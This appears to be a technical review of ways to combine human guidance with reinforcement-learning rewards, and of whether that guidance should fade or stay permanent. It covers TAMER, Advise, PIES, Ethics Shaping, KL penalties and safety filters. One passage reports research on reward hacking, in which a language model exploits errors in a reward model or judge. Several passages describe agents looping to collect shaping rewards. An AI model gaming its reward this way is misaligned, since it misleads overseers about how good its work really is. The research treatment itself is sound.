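$$Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R_t\Big] + \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma_H^{\,t}\, \hat H_t\Big]$$

With reward shaping, the discount factor for ratings, γ_H, must equal the task's, which was 1. The agent therefore keeps adding predicted ratings from further ahead, which takes time and would explain why the damage appeared late. If γ_H is zero, the second sum reduces to Ĥ(s, a), which gives action biasing. Action biasing thus treats a rating as a judgement of one move, as TAMER does.

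The weights probably sharpened the contrast. Reward shaping used a maximum weight of 10, so a predicted rating of 1 could add 10 to a step with a penalty of only 1. That would reward the car for continuing to drive instead of reaching the goal. Knox and colleagues chose the largest weights that had worked in earlier tests, and a smaller one might have avoided the collapse. Action biasing did not collapse even with a weight of 100. It also performed about equally well with models that would have made a pure TAMER agent loop forever from some starting points.

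Knox and Stone (2012), in *Reinforcement Learning from Simultaneous Human and MDP Reward*, retested the four successful techniques on Mountain Car and added a second task, balancing a pole on a moving cart. They tried a range of weights and compared each technique with plain SARSA and pure TAMER. Action biasing and control sharing beat both algorithms on both tasks, in total reward and in final performance. Q augmentation also beat both on the pole task, but by less. Reward shaping made no significant difference on the pole task, even with the best weight they tried. Across the two tasks, it was the least reliable of the four techniques as the weight varied.

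Knox and Stone conclude that a technique does better the more directly it affects the choice of action, and worse the more it affects the learning update. Designers usually add a shaping term to get the agent to explore in better places, and biasing its choices does this without distorting what it learns from the results. But the evidence comes from two small tasks and one learning algorithm, and one of the researchers trained the model for the pole task. Their tests with a live trainer also favoured both techniques, but each condition had only three runs.

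### Treating ratings as evidence

Action biasing still requires the designer to decide how many points "good" is worth. In 2013, Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, in *Policy Shaping*, proposed treating a rating as evidence about which action is right. Their algorithm, Advise, assumes that each "right" or "wrong" label is correct with a fixed probability C, the consistency of the feedback. If an action has received Δ more "right" labels than "wrong" ones, the probability that it is right is

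$$P(\text{right}) = \frac{C^{\Delta}}{C^{\Delta} + (1-C)^{\Delta}}$$

Only the difference Δ between the numbers of "right" and "wrong" labels matters, because one of each cancels out. With C = 0.8, a single "right" label gives a probability of 0.8, and Δ = 2 gives 0.64/(0.64 + 0.04), or about 0.94. If C is 0.5, the labels are no better than coin flips, and the formula gives 0.5 however many there are.

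Griffith and colleagues also assume that the person has one best action in mind for each state, so praise for one action counts against the others. This gives a feedback policy, π_F, which Advise multiplies by the agent's own policy, π_R:

$$\pi_F(s,a) \propto C^{\Delta_{s,a}}(1-C)^{\sum_{j\neq a}\Delta_{s,j}}, \qquad \pi \propto \pi_R \times \pi_F$$

The agent's own policy comes from Bayesian Q-learning, which keeps a range of plausible values for each action and uses it to estimate the probability that the action is best. Suppose the operator has labelled the familiar route "right" twice and the new one not at all. The feedback gives odds of 16 to 1 for the familiar route. If the robot's own experience gives odds of 99 to 1 for the new route, the combined odds are 99 to 16 for the new route, and the robot takes it 86 per cent of the time. Advise doesn't need a schedule for fading out the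 feedback, because the agent's own evidence can outweigh the labels as it accumulates.

This works less well if the operator keeps labelling. After ten "right" labels, the odds in favour of the familiar route are about a million to one. The formula treats every label as independent evidence, and Griffith and colleagues assume that the person knows the right answer and that errors occur only in conveying it to the agent. The robot's operator makes the same mistake every time, so the labels after the first add no information. Capping the size of Δ would be a simple protection.

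Griffith and colleagues tested Advise on small versions of Pac-Man and Frogger, with a program supplying the labels. The table shows how much each method gained over an unguided agent in 300 episodes, as a fraction of the maximum possible reward. (The published table interchanges the settings for the two middle cases. The settings here follow the text of the paper.)

| Labels | Game | Reward shaping | Action biasing | Control sharing | Advise |
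|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every action, all correct | Pac-Man | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.34 | 0.77 |
| | Frogger | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.45 |
| Every action, 55% correct | Pac-Man | −0.47 | −0.33 | −2.87 | −0.01 |
| | Frogger | 0.00 | 0.05 | −0.32 | 0.02 |
| 10% of actions, all correct | Pac-Man | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.21 |
| | Frogger | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.16 |
| 50% of actions, 80% correct | Pac-Man | 0.17 | 0.25 | −0.18 | 0.13 |
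| | Frogger | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.22 |

Advise did best in six of the eight cases and never did noticeably worse than the unguided agent. Control sharing, which had done so well for Knox and Stone, came last every time. It leaves each decision either to the feedback or to the agent, so it cannot combine information from both. Reward shaping, as usual, led to loops. In Frogger, any reward above 1 for a "right" label could trap the agent in a loop, while in Pac-Man the agent moved back and forth between two squares until the ghost drove it away.

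The comparison favours Advise, because Griffith and colleagues gave it the true value of C and tuned the other methods only for perfect labels. They acknowledge that other settings might have worked better with poor labels. In their tests, action biasing worked better with a large reward when labels were consistent and with a small one when they were inconsistent. A designer who knows C could therefore improve action biasing too, but would have to find a better reward size by experiment.

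The settings also depended on the size of the task. In a larger Frogger with 33,360 labelled states, the other three methods had almost no effect because their weights faded long before the agent finished learning. Advise still helped without retuning.

The designer has to estimate C. When the true value was 0.8, an estimate of 0.55 made Advise little better than no guidance. An estimate of 1 sped up learning in these tests, but it is risky because it makes a single uncontradicted label decisive. The tests involved no human participants and left out the delay between an action and its rating.

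### Learning the advice separately

Behboudian and colleagues wanted a method that would accept any advice and still guarantee the best policy in the end. After finding the error in dynamic potential-based advice, they proposed policy-invariant explicit shaping, or PIES. The agent learns its action values from the task reward alone. It also learns a second table, Φ, from the advice, using the earlier method's update rule without the minus sign. It adds the two when it chooses an action in episode e:

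$$a = \arg\max_a\big[\,Q(s,a) + w_e\,\Phi(s,a)\,\big], \qquad w_e = \max\Big(0,\; 1-\frac{e-1}{N}\Big)$$

(Behboudian and colleagues reverse the sign of the advice and then subtract Φ, which gives the same choices.) With N = 50, the weight is 0.5 in episode 26 and zero from episode 51.

Action biasing uses the predicted rating of the next move, whereas Φ adds up the advice the agent expects to receive from that move onwards. A PIES agent can therefore choose a move nobody recommended if it leads to a series of recommended ones. Adding up advice also makes loops attractive again, but only in Φ, so they stop influencing the agent's choices when Φ's weight reaches zero.

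PIES found the best policy on the two-by-two grid where advice to move away from the goal had misled the earlier method. With good advice, it learned only slightly faster than an unguided agent, because the grid is so easy. The gains were clearer on the 20-by-20 grid and the pole-balancing task, where PIES also beat the corrected version of dynamic potential-based advice. Behboudian and colleagues tested only good advice on these larger tasks.

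They also chose the fade schedule to suit the advice. On the small grid, they tried N = 5, 10, 20 and 50, and the best value was 5 for bad advice and 50 for good advice. Someone using PIES on a new task would not know which kind of advice they had. *Bandit-Based Policy Invariant Explicit Shaping for Incorporating External Advice in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out that a fixed schedule can waste training on bad advice or drop good advice too soon.

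The guarantee applies to the behavior the agent settles on if it learns for long enough. Bahrpeyma notes that it holds under the method's stated conditions. For this kind of learning, the conditions usually include trying every action in every state again and again. An agent that stops exploring when the advice ends may keep avoiding actions that the advice wrongly taught it to avoid.

### Giving uncertain advice before training

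A person can also shape the policy before the agent takes its first step. *Complex Model Transformations by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Human Guidance* (Dagenais and David, 2025) does this for a software engineering problem in which an agent has to find a sequence of rules that turns one model of a system into another. In the paper's simpler test case, a truck has to cross a frozen lake of 12 by 12 squares, a fifth of which are holes. It earns a reward of 1 for reaching the far corner and nothing otherwise.

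The adviser rates some squares from −2 to +2 and gives each rating an uncertainty u between 0 and 1. The program converts each rating into amounts of belief and disbelief that add up to 1 − u, then combines them with the agent's starting policy, which gives each of the four directions a probability of 25 per cent. If the adviser rates the goal +2 with an uncertainty of 0.5, the probability of moving to the goal from the square next to it rises to 40 per cent, then drops to about 35 per cent when the program rescales the four probabilities to add up to 100 per cent. The agent then trains on the task reward alone and can gradually overwrite the advice.

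The table shows how many of 10,000 attempts succeeded, averaged over 30 experiments. An agent without advice succeeded 698 times.

| Uncertainty | Advice on 10% of squares | Advice on 5% of squares |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9,768 | 8,051 |
| 0.2 | 8,538 | 5,288 |
| 0.4 | 6,121 | 2,135 |
| 0.6 | 3,489 | 2,247 |
| 0.8 | 1,126 | 1,109 |

Advice on about 14 squares raised the success rate from 7 per cent to 98 per cent. The gains were statistically significant at uncertainty levels up to 0.4, but not at 0.6 or above. Dagenais and David conclude that even uncertain guidance is useful.

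The adviser was one of the researchers, who could see the whole map, and the experiment set the uncertainty artificially. It therefore shows the effect of giving good advice less influence, but doesn't test bad advice from an unsure person. Bad advice given with full confidence could do lasting harm. If the adviser wrongly rates a safe square −2 with no uncertainty, the combined probability of moving there is zero, so the agent initially has no chance of discovering the mistake.

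### What biased choices cost

An agent can learn only from what it tries, so guidance that doesn't change the reward can still keep it from finding a better policy. Suppose the delivery robot knows the familiar route well and all its estimates for the new one are zero. With an exploration rate of 0.1, it sets out on the new route about once in 20 runs. At each of the next two points it can go on or turn back. An unguided robot that breaks ties at random goes on half the time, so it completes the route about once in 80 runs. If the robot follows a feedback model that scores turning back higher, it goes on only when it explores, and it completes the route about once in 8,000 runs.

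This remains true even when the weight is tiny, because any positive weight breaks a tie. Multiplying the weight by 0.98 after every episode never brings it to zero, so the robot could keep turning back long after the guidance has become negligible elsewhere. A schedule that ends at exactly zero, as in PIES, restores the one-in-80 chance if the robot is still exploring.

The effect of guidance also depends on the learning algorithm. SARSA estimates the value of the agent's actual behavior, including its behavior under guidance. As long as the guided robot nearly always turns back, SARSA's estimate for the first move onto the new route will be close to zero. Q-learning calculates the value of each move as if the best known action will follow, so a few completed trips are enough to bring its estimate close to 8.10.

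Biasing choices also requires access to how the agent selects actions, whereas a designer can add a shaping term with a wrapper around the environment and leave the learning program unchanged. Basic action biasing needs a list of actions with a value for each, and an agent that outputs a continuous steering angle for a car has no such list. Some algorithms also assume that all their data come from the agent's own policy, so the designer must make the bias part of that policy or correct for it during training.

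Finally, the guidance may have no lasting effect once its weight reaches zero. The agent keeps what it has learned about the task reward, which is enough if the person was only showing it how to earn more of that reward. But if the operator steered the robot away from a school playground and the task reward ignores playgrounds, the robot will return to the shortcut when the guidance ends. To make the preference last, a designer has to keep the bias on or add the preference to the task reward.

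## Deciding whether guidance should fade or stay

Before choosing a schedule for fading guidance, a designer should check whether the task reward describes the job correctly. If it does, and people are only showing the agent how to earn that reward, the guidance can fade. If people know something that the task reward leaves out, such as a safety limit or a social norm, their guidance should stay, because fading it would remove that requirement from the agent's objective.

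Guidance is usually a requirement if the operator would still object to the behaviour even if it earned more task reward, and help if not. The delivery robot's operator distrusts the new route but would have no reason to object after learning that it earns a reward of 10 instead of 8, so guidance against that route is help. An operator who keeps the robot out of a school playground would object however much time the shortcut saved, so that guidance is a requirement.

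Suppose the playground shortcut takes two moves and also ends with a reward of 10. Its task return is 0.9 × 10 = 9, which beats the new route's 8.10. A penalty of 5 on the first move into the playground lowers the shortcut's return to 4. If the designer cuts the penalty by 2 per cent after every episode, as Knox and Stone did with their ratings, the penalty drops below 0.9, the difference between the two task returns, after 85 episodes, and the shortcut is the best policy from then on.

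Some operators will accept the shortcut only when the delivery matters enough. They might allow it for urgent medicine but not for a pizza. The designer can express that preference with a constant penalty, as long as its size matches the smallest benefit that the operator thinks would justify the shortcut.

### The case for fading

The usual argument for fading guidance is that teachers make mistakes. Knox and Stone regard human ratings as flawed, so they want the task reward to override the ratings wherever the two still disagree at the end of training. Wu and Lin (2018) keep their guidance permanently in *A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents*, but even they concede that people may behave suboptimally because they don't know of a better solution.

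Advice also loses value as the agent improves. Most of TAMER's Tetris trainers stopped giving feedback within a few games, although far better play was possible. Designers judge the finished agent by its task return, so advocates of fading want the last part of training to optimise exactly that.

These are good arguments when the task reward is complete. They say nothing about the playground.

### The case for raising the weight

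Kim (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control*, suggests that guidance might need to grow during training. The guidance in this study comes from brain signals. When people see a robot make a mistake, electrodes on the scalp pick up a response called an error-related potential. A neural network estimates the probability p of that response, and the agent's reward combines the task reward with a weighted 1 − p term.

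The agent controls a simulated robot arm that has to move a can past several obstacles. The task reward goes up for success and down for collisions. People also like the arm to keep some distance from the obstacles, which the task reward does not account for. The table gives average results for the last third of training.

| Training reward | Success rate | Deviation from the ideal path |
|---|---|---|
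| Task reward alone | 0.00 | 0.52 |
| Task reward and brain signals | 0.39 | 0.45 |
| Task reward and hand-designed guidance | 0.54 | 0.43 |

Kim's default weight on the brain signals was 0.1. Kim also tested 0.4, which gave moderate gains, and 0.7, which gave the fastest learning and the highest returns late in training. Kim proposes starting with a low weight so that the agent explores, then raising it to emphasise people's preferences.

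The experiment did not test that proposal, because each run used a constant weight. The highest weight sped up early learning, which is a reason to start with a high weight. The signals seem to have worked mainly as help, since the agent hardly ever succeeded without them. Kim did not report how far the arm stayed from obstacles, which would have been the best evidence for treating the guidance as a requirement.

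Kim replayed recordings of 12 people who had watched a real robot in an earlier experiment, so nobody watched the simulated arm. For the replayed signals to carry information about the arm's behaviour, the program must have labelled which moments counted as mistakes.

The evidence for starting low is stronger when the guidance is a penalty. *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (2025) reports that heavy penalties early in training can leave an agent overcautious, because it stops exploring and collects too little experience to correct its initial estimates. But a small penalty can leave the agent less safe. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (2021) varied the penalty for safety overrides on a simulated running robot. With larger penalties, the robot learned to be safe sooner and was safer at deployment, but it earned less task reward. A rising penalty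 therefore suits a simulator, or a robot with a separate system that blocks dangerous actions while the penalty is still small.

### A permanent term for social norms

Wu and Lin's method, Ethics Shaping, has no fade schedule. It assumes that most human behaviour is ethical, whatever goal people are pursuing, and compares the agent's policy π with a policy π_H estimated from records of human behaviour:

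$$F(s,a)=\begin{cases}-c_n\,D & \text{if } \pi(a\mid s)>\pi_H(a\mid s) \text{ and } \pi_H(a\mid s)<\tau_n\\ +c_p\,D & \text{if } \pi(a\mid s)<\pi_H(a\mid s) \text{ and } \pi_H(a\mid s)>\tau_p\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the human policy, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. The threshold τ_n is close to 0 and τ_p is high, so the agent receives a penalty for actions people almost never take and a bonus for actions they nearly always take. The designer sets the sizes of the penalty and bonus with c_n and c_p.

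The penalty shrinks without a schedule as the agent comes to behave more like people, and grows again if the agent starts to behave less like them. Suppose people step over a baby 2 per cent of the time and go round it otherwise. D is 1.27 if the agent steps over the baby half the time, and 0.016 if it does so 5 per cent of the time. Because the penalty is so small when violations are rare, a violation that earns extra task reward might become rare without disappearing.

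Wu and Lin tested Ethics Shaping on three small tasks. In the first, a robot crosses a room of 100 squares to fetch milk. The room contains 16 babies, five of them crying, but none of them affect the task reward. With Ethics Shaping, the robot crossed fewer quiet babies and comforted more crying ones, and it learned the route about as fast as it did without the method. It also comforted more babies than the simulated people whose behaviour it had learned from, because it could plan ahead. In the second task, a car hit far fewer injured cats with no significant change in collisions or task reward. In the third, the car rescued more elderly people from traffic but earned slightly less task reward.

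All the "human" data came from programs that followed the desired rules, so the tests don't show whether real behaviour reveals norms this clearly. The formula also doesn't distinguish norms from habits. If no courier ever takes the delivery robot's new route, the term can penalise that route forever. Wu and Lin ask for data from people with many different goals to reduce such biases. In the cat task, the rules put avoiding cats ahead of avoiding other cars, a questionable priority that a permanent term would keep in place.

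Permanent guidance terms are not unusual. Xiao and colleagues kept the weights on their agreement bonus constant, and Al Nahian and colleagues also left their norm scores in the reward.

### The reference-model penalty

Developers of language models face the same decision about a penalty for drifting away from a reference model, usually a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the objective, in slightly different notation, as

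$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\,[r(y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here r(y) is the reward for response y, and β serves as the guidance weight. If β is zero, the objective does not depend on the reference model, and training can erase abilities that the reward does not measure.

When a program can check the answers, the penalty for drifting from the starting model is mostly an aid to training, since few people would object to a large drift that led the model to solve more mathematics problems. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the technical report on a large Chinese model, says that different domains benefit from different penalty strengths, and that mathematics can go better with a weak penalty or none. In *Self-Aligned Reward* (2025), dropping the penalty raised a small model's average accuracy on five sets of mathematics problems only from 53.37 to 53.97 per cent. *PrAg-PO*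 (2026) found that a strong penalty (β = 0.04) delayed the collapse of training but substantially lowered accuracy.

The answer changes when the reward comes from a reward model or from another language model acting as judge. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) warn in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that dropping the penalty in this case risks reward hacking, in which the model exploits errors in the reward. Some protection has to stay, because people would still object to a wrong answer that fooled the judge, but it need not be this penalty. Ackermann and colleagues got better results by steering training towards solutions where small changes to the model barely affect its reward, because the reward tends to be more accurate there.

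The evidence on protecting other abilities is mixed. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) scores models on two domains. In one comparison, adding the usual penalty raised one average score from 4.11 to 34.35 and lowered the other from 73.98 to 61.14. In another, the same kind of penalty lowered both scores, from 56.00 to 23.59 and from 49.09 to 37.30. In *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026), continuing to train on some of the model's earlier data worked better, and all five data mixtures beat every penalised run on a test of general knowledge.

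*Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (2025) offers some support for keeping the penalty. Models trained with the penalty on problems with checkable answers improved at mathematics and coding, and their harmfulness hardly changed, whereas training on example answers made models more harmful. The comparison changes the whole training method, so it does not isolate the penalty's effect.

Other developers fade the penalty. *ReToolSQL* (2026), which trains a model to write database queries, lowers β from 0.005 to 0.001 and then to zero. Accuracy was about 2 per cent better than with no penalty. The comparison did not include a constant penalty, so the benefit may come from having a penalty early rather than from fading it. *Dropout-GRPO* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to fade the penalty: a constant one keeps pushing the model in the same direction until it cancels the push from the reward,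 and the model stops changing.

NVIDIA's *Scaling Up RL* (2025) keeps β constant at 0.0001 but periodically replaces the reference model with a recent copy of the model being trained. The penalty then limits how far the model can move between replacements, but not in total. It can stabilise training, but it cannot preserve a requirement that only the original reference model satisfied.

### Paying less for answers reached with help

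Good guidance can still do harm if the agent comes to depend on it. Liu and colleagues guard against this in SocraticPO by giving the student language model a smaller reward for answers it reaches after a hint. They compared this rule with two alternatives, using either a copy of the student's original model or a larger model as the teacher. The table shows average accuracy (%) on questions from four sciences.

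| Reward for a correct answer after a hint | Same model as teacher | Larger teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Full reward | 71.88 | 70.57 |
| 0.8 times the reward for each hint | 74.06 | 72.59 |
| Average reward of earlier attempts | 74.98 | 76.24 |

The same learning algorithm with no teacher reached 73.88 per cent. Students that earned the full reward for assisted answers did worse than this, and the shortfall was greater with the larger teacher. These students quickly got better at using hints, but that did not carry over to answering alone.

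The table gives less evidence about which reduction is best. The student answered about 55 per cent of test questions correctly before training, so Liu and colleagues' rule probably rewarded an assisted answer with much less than 0.8 early in training. A lower fixed factor might have worked as well.

Teachers with access to the correct answer usually produced worse students, perhaps because their hints gave too much away. The hints in this scheme are meant to help students who must ultimately answer without them, so the lower reward should stay in place for as long as hints are given.

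### Combining the two kinds of guidance

Many projects need both kinds of guidance. A designer can give each its own term:

$$R' = R + w\,F_{\text{help}} - \lambda\,C$$

C counts breaches of the requirement. The weight w falls to zero, while λ stays constant. For the delivery robot, F_help could be the bonus for agreeing with the operator, and C could count how often the robot enters the playground. With λ at 5, once the bonus has faded, the new route has the highest return at 8.10, compared with 6.48 for the familiar route and 4 for the shortcut.

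Operators usually rate the agent or take over from it without giving a reason, which makes it hard to decide whether their guidance should fade or stay. The designer could give the operator two buttons, one for "I would do this differently" and one for "never do this", and train a separate feedback model on the data from each.

If no amount of task reward could justify a breach, the designer should use a hard constraint, because a large enough reward can always outweigh a finite penalty. Saunders and colleagues never switch off the network that blocks catastrophic actions. In Pong, the network also protected agents it had not been trained on. One had previously been rewarded for entering the forbidden zone, but the network blocked every attempt and the agent still mastered the game. This protection does not depend on what the agent has learned, but it can fail when the network misses a danger,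 as happened in Road Runner.

Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, combine a constraint with a penalty for a small drone. A safety filter uses a model of the drone's motion to find the smallest change to each command that keeps the drone within its limits. The agent then pays for the size of the change:

$$R' = R - \alpha\,\lVert u_{\text{agent}}-u_{\text{safe}}\rVert^2$$

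The filter keeps the drone safe, and the penalty discourages the agent from relying on it. *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (2022) tests a similar penalty for triggering a safety override, meant to teach the agent to act correctly without one. But Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues warn that an agent trained with a filter may come to depend on it and perform poorly without it, and that even a penalised agent may choose unsafe actions. They assume that the filter stays on in the finished system.

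### Whether agents relapse

There is little direct evidence on what happens when a safety penalty ends. A clean test would be to train an agent until it stops breaching a limit, then remove the penalty and keep training, but none of the studies described here did this.

The closest evidence comes from Saunders and colleagues' unblocked Pong agents, which kept forgetting to avoid the forbidden zone even while they were penalised for entering it. Even in an agent that had mastered the game, the probability of a forbidden move kept varying between one in a billion and 30 per cent. Each entry brought a penalty that trained the agents to avoid the zone again. Without the penalty, they would probably have relapsed more.

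Safety violations can also return when the task changes. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (2026) trained agents on a sequence of tasks with the same safety limits throughout. With every method, violations rose at the start of each new task. *Safer Reinforcement Learning through Transferable Instinct Networks* (2021) warns that an agent may forget how to avoid hazards when it retrains for a new task.

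Once the penalty is removed, an agent will tend to relapse into a breach that earns task reward, such as the playground shortcut. In Pong, the ordinary game gives the agent no reason to avoid the forbidden zone, so it can drift back in. Both kinds of relapse require further learning, so the safest course is to keep the penalty until the last training update and then freeze the policy. This approach reduced attempted breaches in Pong. If training has to continue without the penalty, the designer should also train a second copy of the agent with the penalty and compare how often the two breach the limit.

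## Choosing how fast guidance fades

The best speed for fading guidance depends on both the task and the quality of the advice. With good advice, Behboudian and colleagues got their best results by fading the guidance over 50 episodes on the two-by-two grid, 100 on the 20-by-20 grid and 200 on pole balancing.

### Schedules that follow a clock

The simplest schedules depend only on k, the number of episodes the agent has completed. A linear fade has one setting, the number of episodes L after which the weight reaches zero. An exponential fade multiplies the weight by a fixed factor d after every episode, as Knox and Stone did with a factor of 0.98. A stepwise fade keeps the weight constant for m episodes at a time and multiplies it by a factor c between stages. If the weight starts at 1, the three formulas are

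$$w_k=\max\Big(0,\,1-\frac{k}{L}\Big),\qquad w_k=d^{\,k},\qquad w_k=c^{\lfloor k/m\rfloor}$$

where the half-brackets mean rounding down.

Suppose the delivery robot gets a bonus of 1, multiplied by a weight w, for every move its operator would also make. During training, the familiar route has a return of 6.48 + 2.71w and the new route stays at 8.10, so the new route is the best policy once w is below 1.62/2.71, or 0.598. If w is 0.99^k after k episodes, it is 0.599 after 51 episodes and 0.593 after 52, so the new route becomes the best policy again at episode 52. With a linear fade over 100 episodes, this happens at episode 41.

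A larger bonus delays the change. The table shows the episode at which the new route becomes the best policy for different bonuses.

| Schedule | Bonus of 1 | Bonus of 2 | Bonus of 5 | Bonus of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear over 100 episodes | 41 | 71 | 89 | 95 |
| Multiplied by 0.99 every episode | 52 | 121 | 212 | 281 |
| Halved every 50 episodes | 50 | 100 | 200 | 250 |

Under the exponential fade, each doubling of the bonus delays the point at which the new route becomes the best policy by about 69 episodes, the time the weight takes to halve. Under the linear fade, the new route is the best policy by episode 100, however large the bonus is. A designer who is unsure whether the bonus is too large is therefore safer with a linear fade, or with an exponential one that drops to exactly zero at a set point.

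These calculations use the gap of 1.62 between the two routes, which a designer would not normally know. A designer can more easily decide how much task return would be acceptable to lose. At weight w, the best policy for the shaped reward loses at most 2.71wb in task return, where b is the bonus. To keep the loss below 0.1 with a bonus of 1, the weight has to fall below 0.037, which takes 329 episodes with the exponential fade and 97 with the linear one.

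The robot may switch routes much later than the table suggests, because it still has to discover that the new route is better, and its exploration rate may have dropped too far by then. A stepwise fade helps the designer notice this. The reward stays fixed within each stage, so the agent has time to adapt, and the designer can measure the task return before lowering the weight again. The drawback is that the reward changes abruptly between stages.

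### Fading by visits and by evidence

A clock lowers the weight at the same rate everywhere, including in states the agent has never seen. This was a problem in Griffith and colleagues' larger version of Frogger, where the guidance faded long before the agent had finished learning. The alternative is to count how often the agent has made each move and lower the weight for that move alone:

$$w(s,a)=\frac{n_0}{n_0+n(s,a)}$$

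Here n is the number of times the agent has taken action a in state s. The designer sets n₀, the number of visits at which the weight falls to one half.

Marom and Rosman (2018), in *Belief Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, derive this formula from Bayesian statistics. The designer states a prior belief about the reward for each move, the program updates the belief whenever the agent makes that move, and the agent trains on the updated estimate instead of the raw reward. If the move always earns μ and the designer's initial guess is μ₀, the estimate after n visits is

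$$\hat r=\frac{n_0}{n_0+n}\,\mu_0+\frac{n}{n_0+n}\,\mu$$

so n₀ is the number of observations that the designer's guess is worth. If rewards vary from visit to visit, the same weights apply to the guess and to the average reward so far, provided the designer models both the rewards and the belief with normal distributions. In that case n₀ is the variance of the rewards divided by the variance of the belief. For rewards with a standard deviation of 2 and a guess with a standard deviation of 0.5, n₀ is 4/0.25 = 16. The guidance therefore lasts longer when the designer is confident or the rewards are noisy.

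If n₀ is 100 and the operator overestimates the reward for every move on the familiar route by 1, the robot has to drive that route 68 times before the new route becomes the best policy. If the overestimate is 10, the robot has to make 1,573 trips, because the weight falls quickly at first and then very slowly.

Fading guidance by visit count works less well when a mistaken belief discourages the agent from making those visits. Suppose the operator wrongly believes that the first move onto the new route deserves a penalty of 5. With n₀ at 100, the robot has to make that move 209 times before the new route looks better than the familiar one. If it tries the new route only once in 20 runs, that would take about 4,200 runs. A penalty that shrank by 1 per cent every run would be small enough after 113. Fading by visits therefore suits bonuses better than penalties, unless something else makes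 the agent visit the places it has learned to avoid.

Marom and Rosman proved that Q-learning with their method still finds the best policy in the long run. The proof assumes the usual conditions for Q-learning, including unlimited visits to every state and action, and that repeated rewards for the same move are independent draws from one distribution. It also assumes that the designer considered the true distribution possible. If not, the estimate settles on the closest distribution the designer did consider, and the guarantee is lost. A designer can save effort by giving a group of similar moves one shared belief, but the guarantee then holds only if every move in the group has the same true reward distribution.

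They tested the method on a 10-by-10 grid where the agent has to jump across a gap. Each jump succeeds 20 per cent of the time, and a failed jump sends the agent back to the start. The designer's beliefs favoured moving towards the edge, jumping, and then moving towards the goal. With the best settings, the agent learned the best policy almost immediately, while potential-based shaping took about 50 episodes and ordinary Q-learning took 700.

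Other settings had problems that appeared only later. With μ₀ at 1 and n₀ at 1,000, the agent got worse between episodes 150 and 200. Its belief in jumping had weakened by then, so failed jumps led it to try other moves before it returned to the right ones. With μ₀ at 100 and n₀ at 10,000, it learned the task at once and would have seemed successful to a designer who stopped watching after 400 episodes. Around episode 500, however, it began walking in and out of the square at the edge to collect the imagined reward.

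### A direct comparison in backgammon

Marom and Rosman also compared fading guidance with constant guidance in backgammon, using neural networks modelled on the first version of TD-Gammon, a well-known program from the 1990s. They trained a standard network on 50,000 games to serve as an opponent. Then they trained new networks for the same number of games, testing them in 500 games against the opponent after every 500 training games.

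One set of beliefs rewarded following simple beginner's advice, such as leaving no piece exposed. A more complex set scaled the reward to the position and applied only where the advice was useful. For each set, one network used beliefs that faded (n₀ was 3,000 for the simple set), while another kept receiving the same shaping reward throughout.

| Guidance | Result against the standard network |
|---|---|
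| None | After 17,000 games, played as well as the simple fading network did after 10,000 |
| Simple, fading | About equal by the end |
| Simple, constant | Better than fading at first, but never won more than 35% of the points |
| Complex, fading | Almost 45% of the points after 10,000 games and 60% by the end |
| Complex, constant | Never won 50% of the points |

This is good evidence for fading guidance that is only roughly right. The constant guidance kept rewarding safe play in positions where a good player would take a risk. However, the comparison used only one size of reward for the simple beliefs, and a smaller constant reward might have done less harm. The published averages also cover batches of games rather than separately trained networks, so they do not show how much the results would vary if training were repeated.

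### Potentials that change over time

A fixed potential leaves the best policy unchanged, so it does not need to fade to protect that policy. A designer may still want to fade a potential that keeps sending the agent to the wrong places. However, multiplying each shaping reward by a falling weight can remove the guarantee that the best policy stays the same.

Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, showed how to avoid this. The program must use the potential of each state as it stood when the agent arrived there. For a fixed potential Φ and a weight w_t that changes during a run, the shaping reward is

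$$F_t=\gamma\,w_{t+1}\Phi(s_{t+1})-w_t\Phi(s_t)$$

The agent receives the first term when it arrives at the next state, and the program subtracts the same amount, adjusted for discounting, when the agent leaves. The shaping rewards therefore still cancel over a run, under the same conditions as for fixed potentials.

The delivery robot's potentials along the familiar route are again 0, 4, 6 and 0, and the weight is 1, 0.5 and 0.25 at the start of the three moves. The table compares the rewards from the correct formula with the ordinary shaping rewards of 3.6, 1.4 and −6 multiplied by these weights.

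| Move | Correct formula | Ordinary reward times weight |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1.80 | 3.60 |
| Second | −0.65 | 0.70 |
| Third | −1.50 | −1.50 |
| Discounted total | 0 | 3.015 |

The second method adds the bonus at nearly full weight and subtracts it at a quarter of the weight. This raises the familiar route's return to 9.50, so it overtakes the new route. The simplest way to fade a potential is to change the weight only between episodes. Both formulas are then the same within each episode, and the bonus always totals zero.

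With a fixed potential, an agent that learns from a table behaves as if it had started with different action values, but Devlin and Kudenko proved that no set of starting values reproduces the effect of a changing potential. When the potential's weight changes, an action's value still reflects the weight in use when the agent last tried it, so the action can look better or worse than it should until the agent tries it again.

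Devlin and Kudenko found that an agent can settle on a policy even if its shaping reward keeps changing, which researchers had thought impossible. They tested this in a maze where the shortest route to the goal takes 41 moves. Whenever the agent entered a square, the program gave that square a new random potential between 0 and 50. In a second version, the upper limit was the agent's distance from the goal, which encouraged the agent to move away. The potentials never settled in either version, but over 100 repetitions the agents still learned the 41-move route. They took longer than agents with no shaping, as one would expect from useless or misleading advice.

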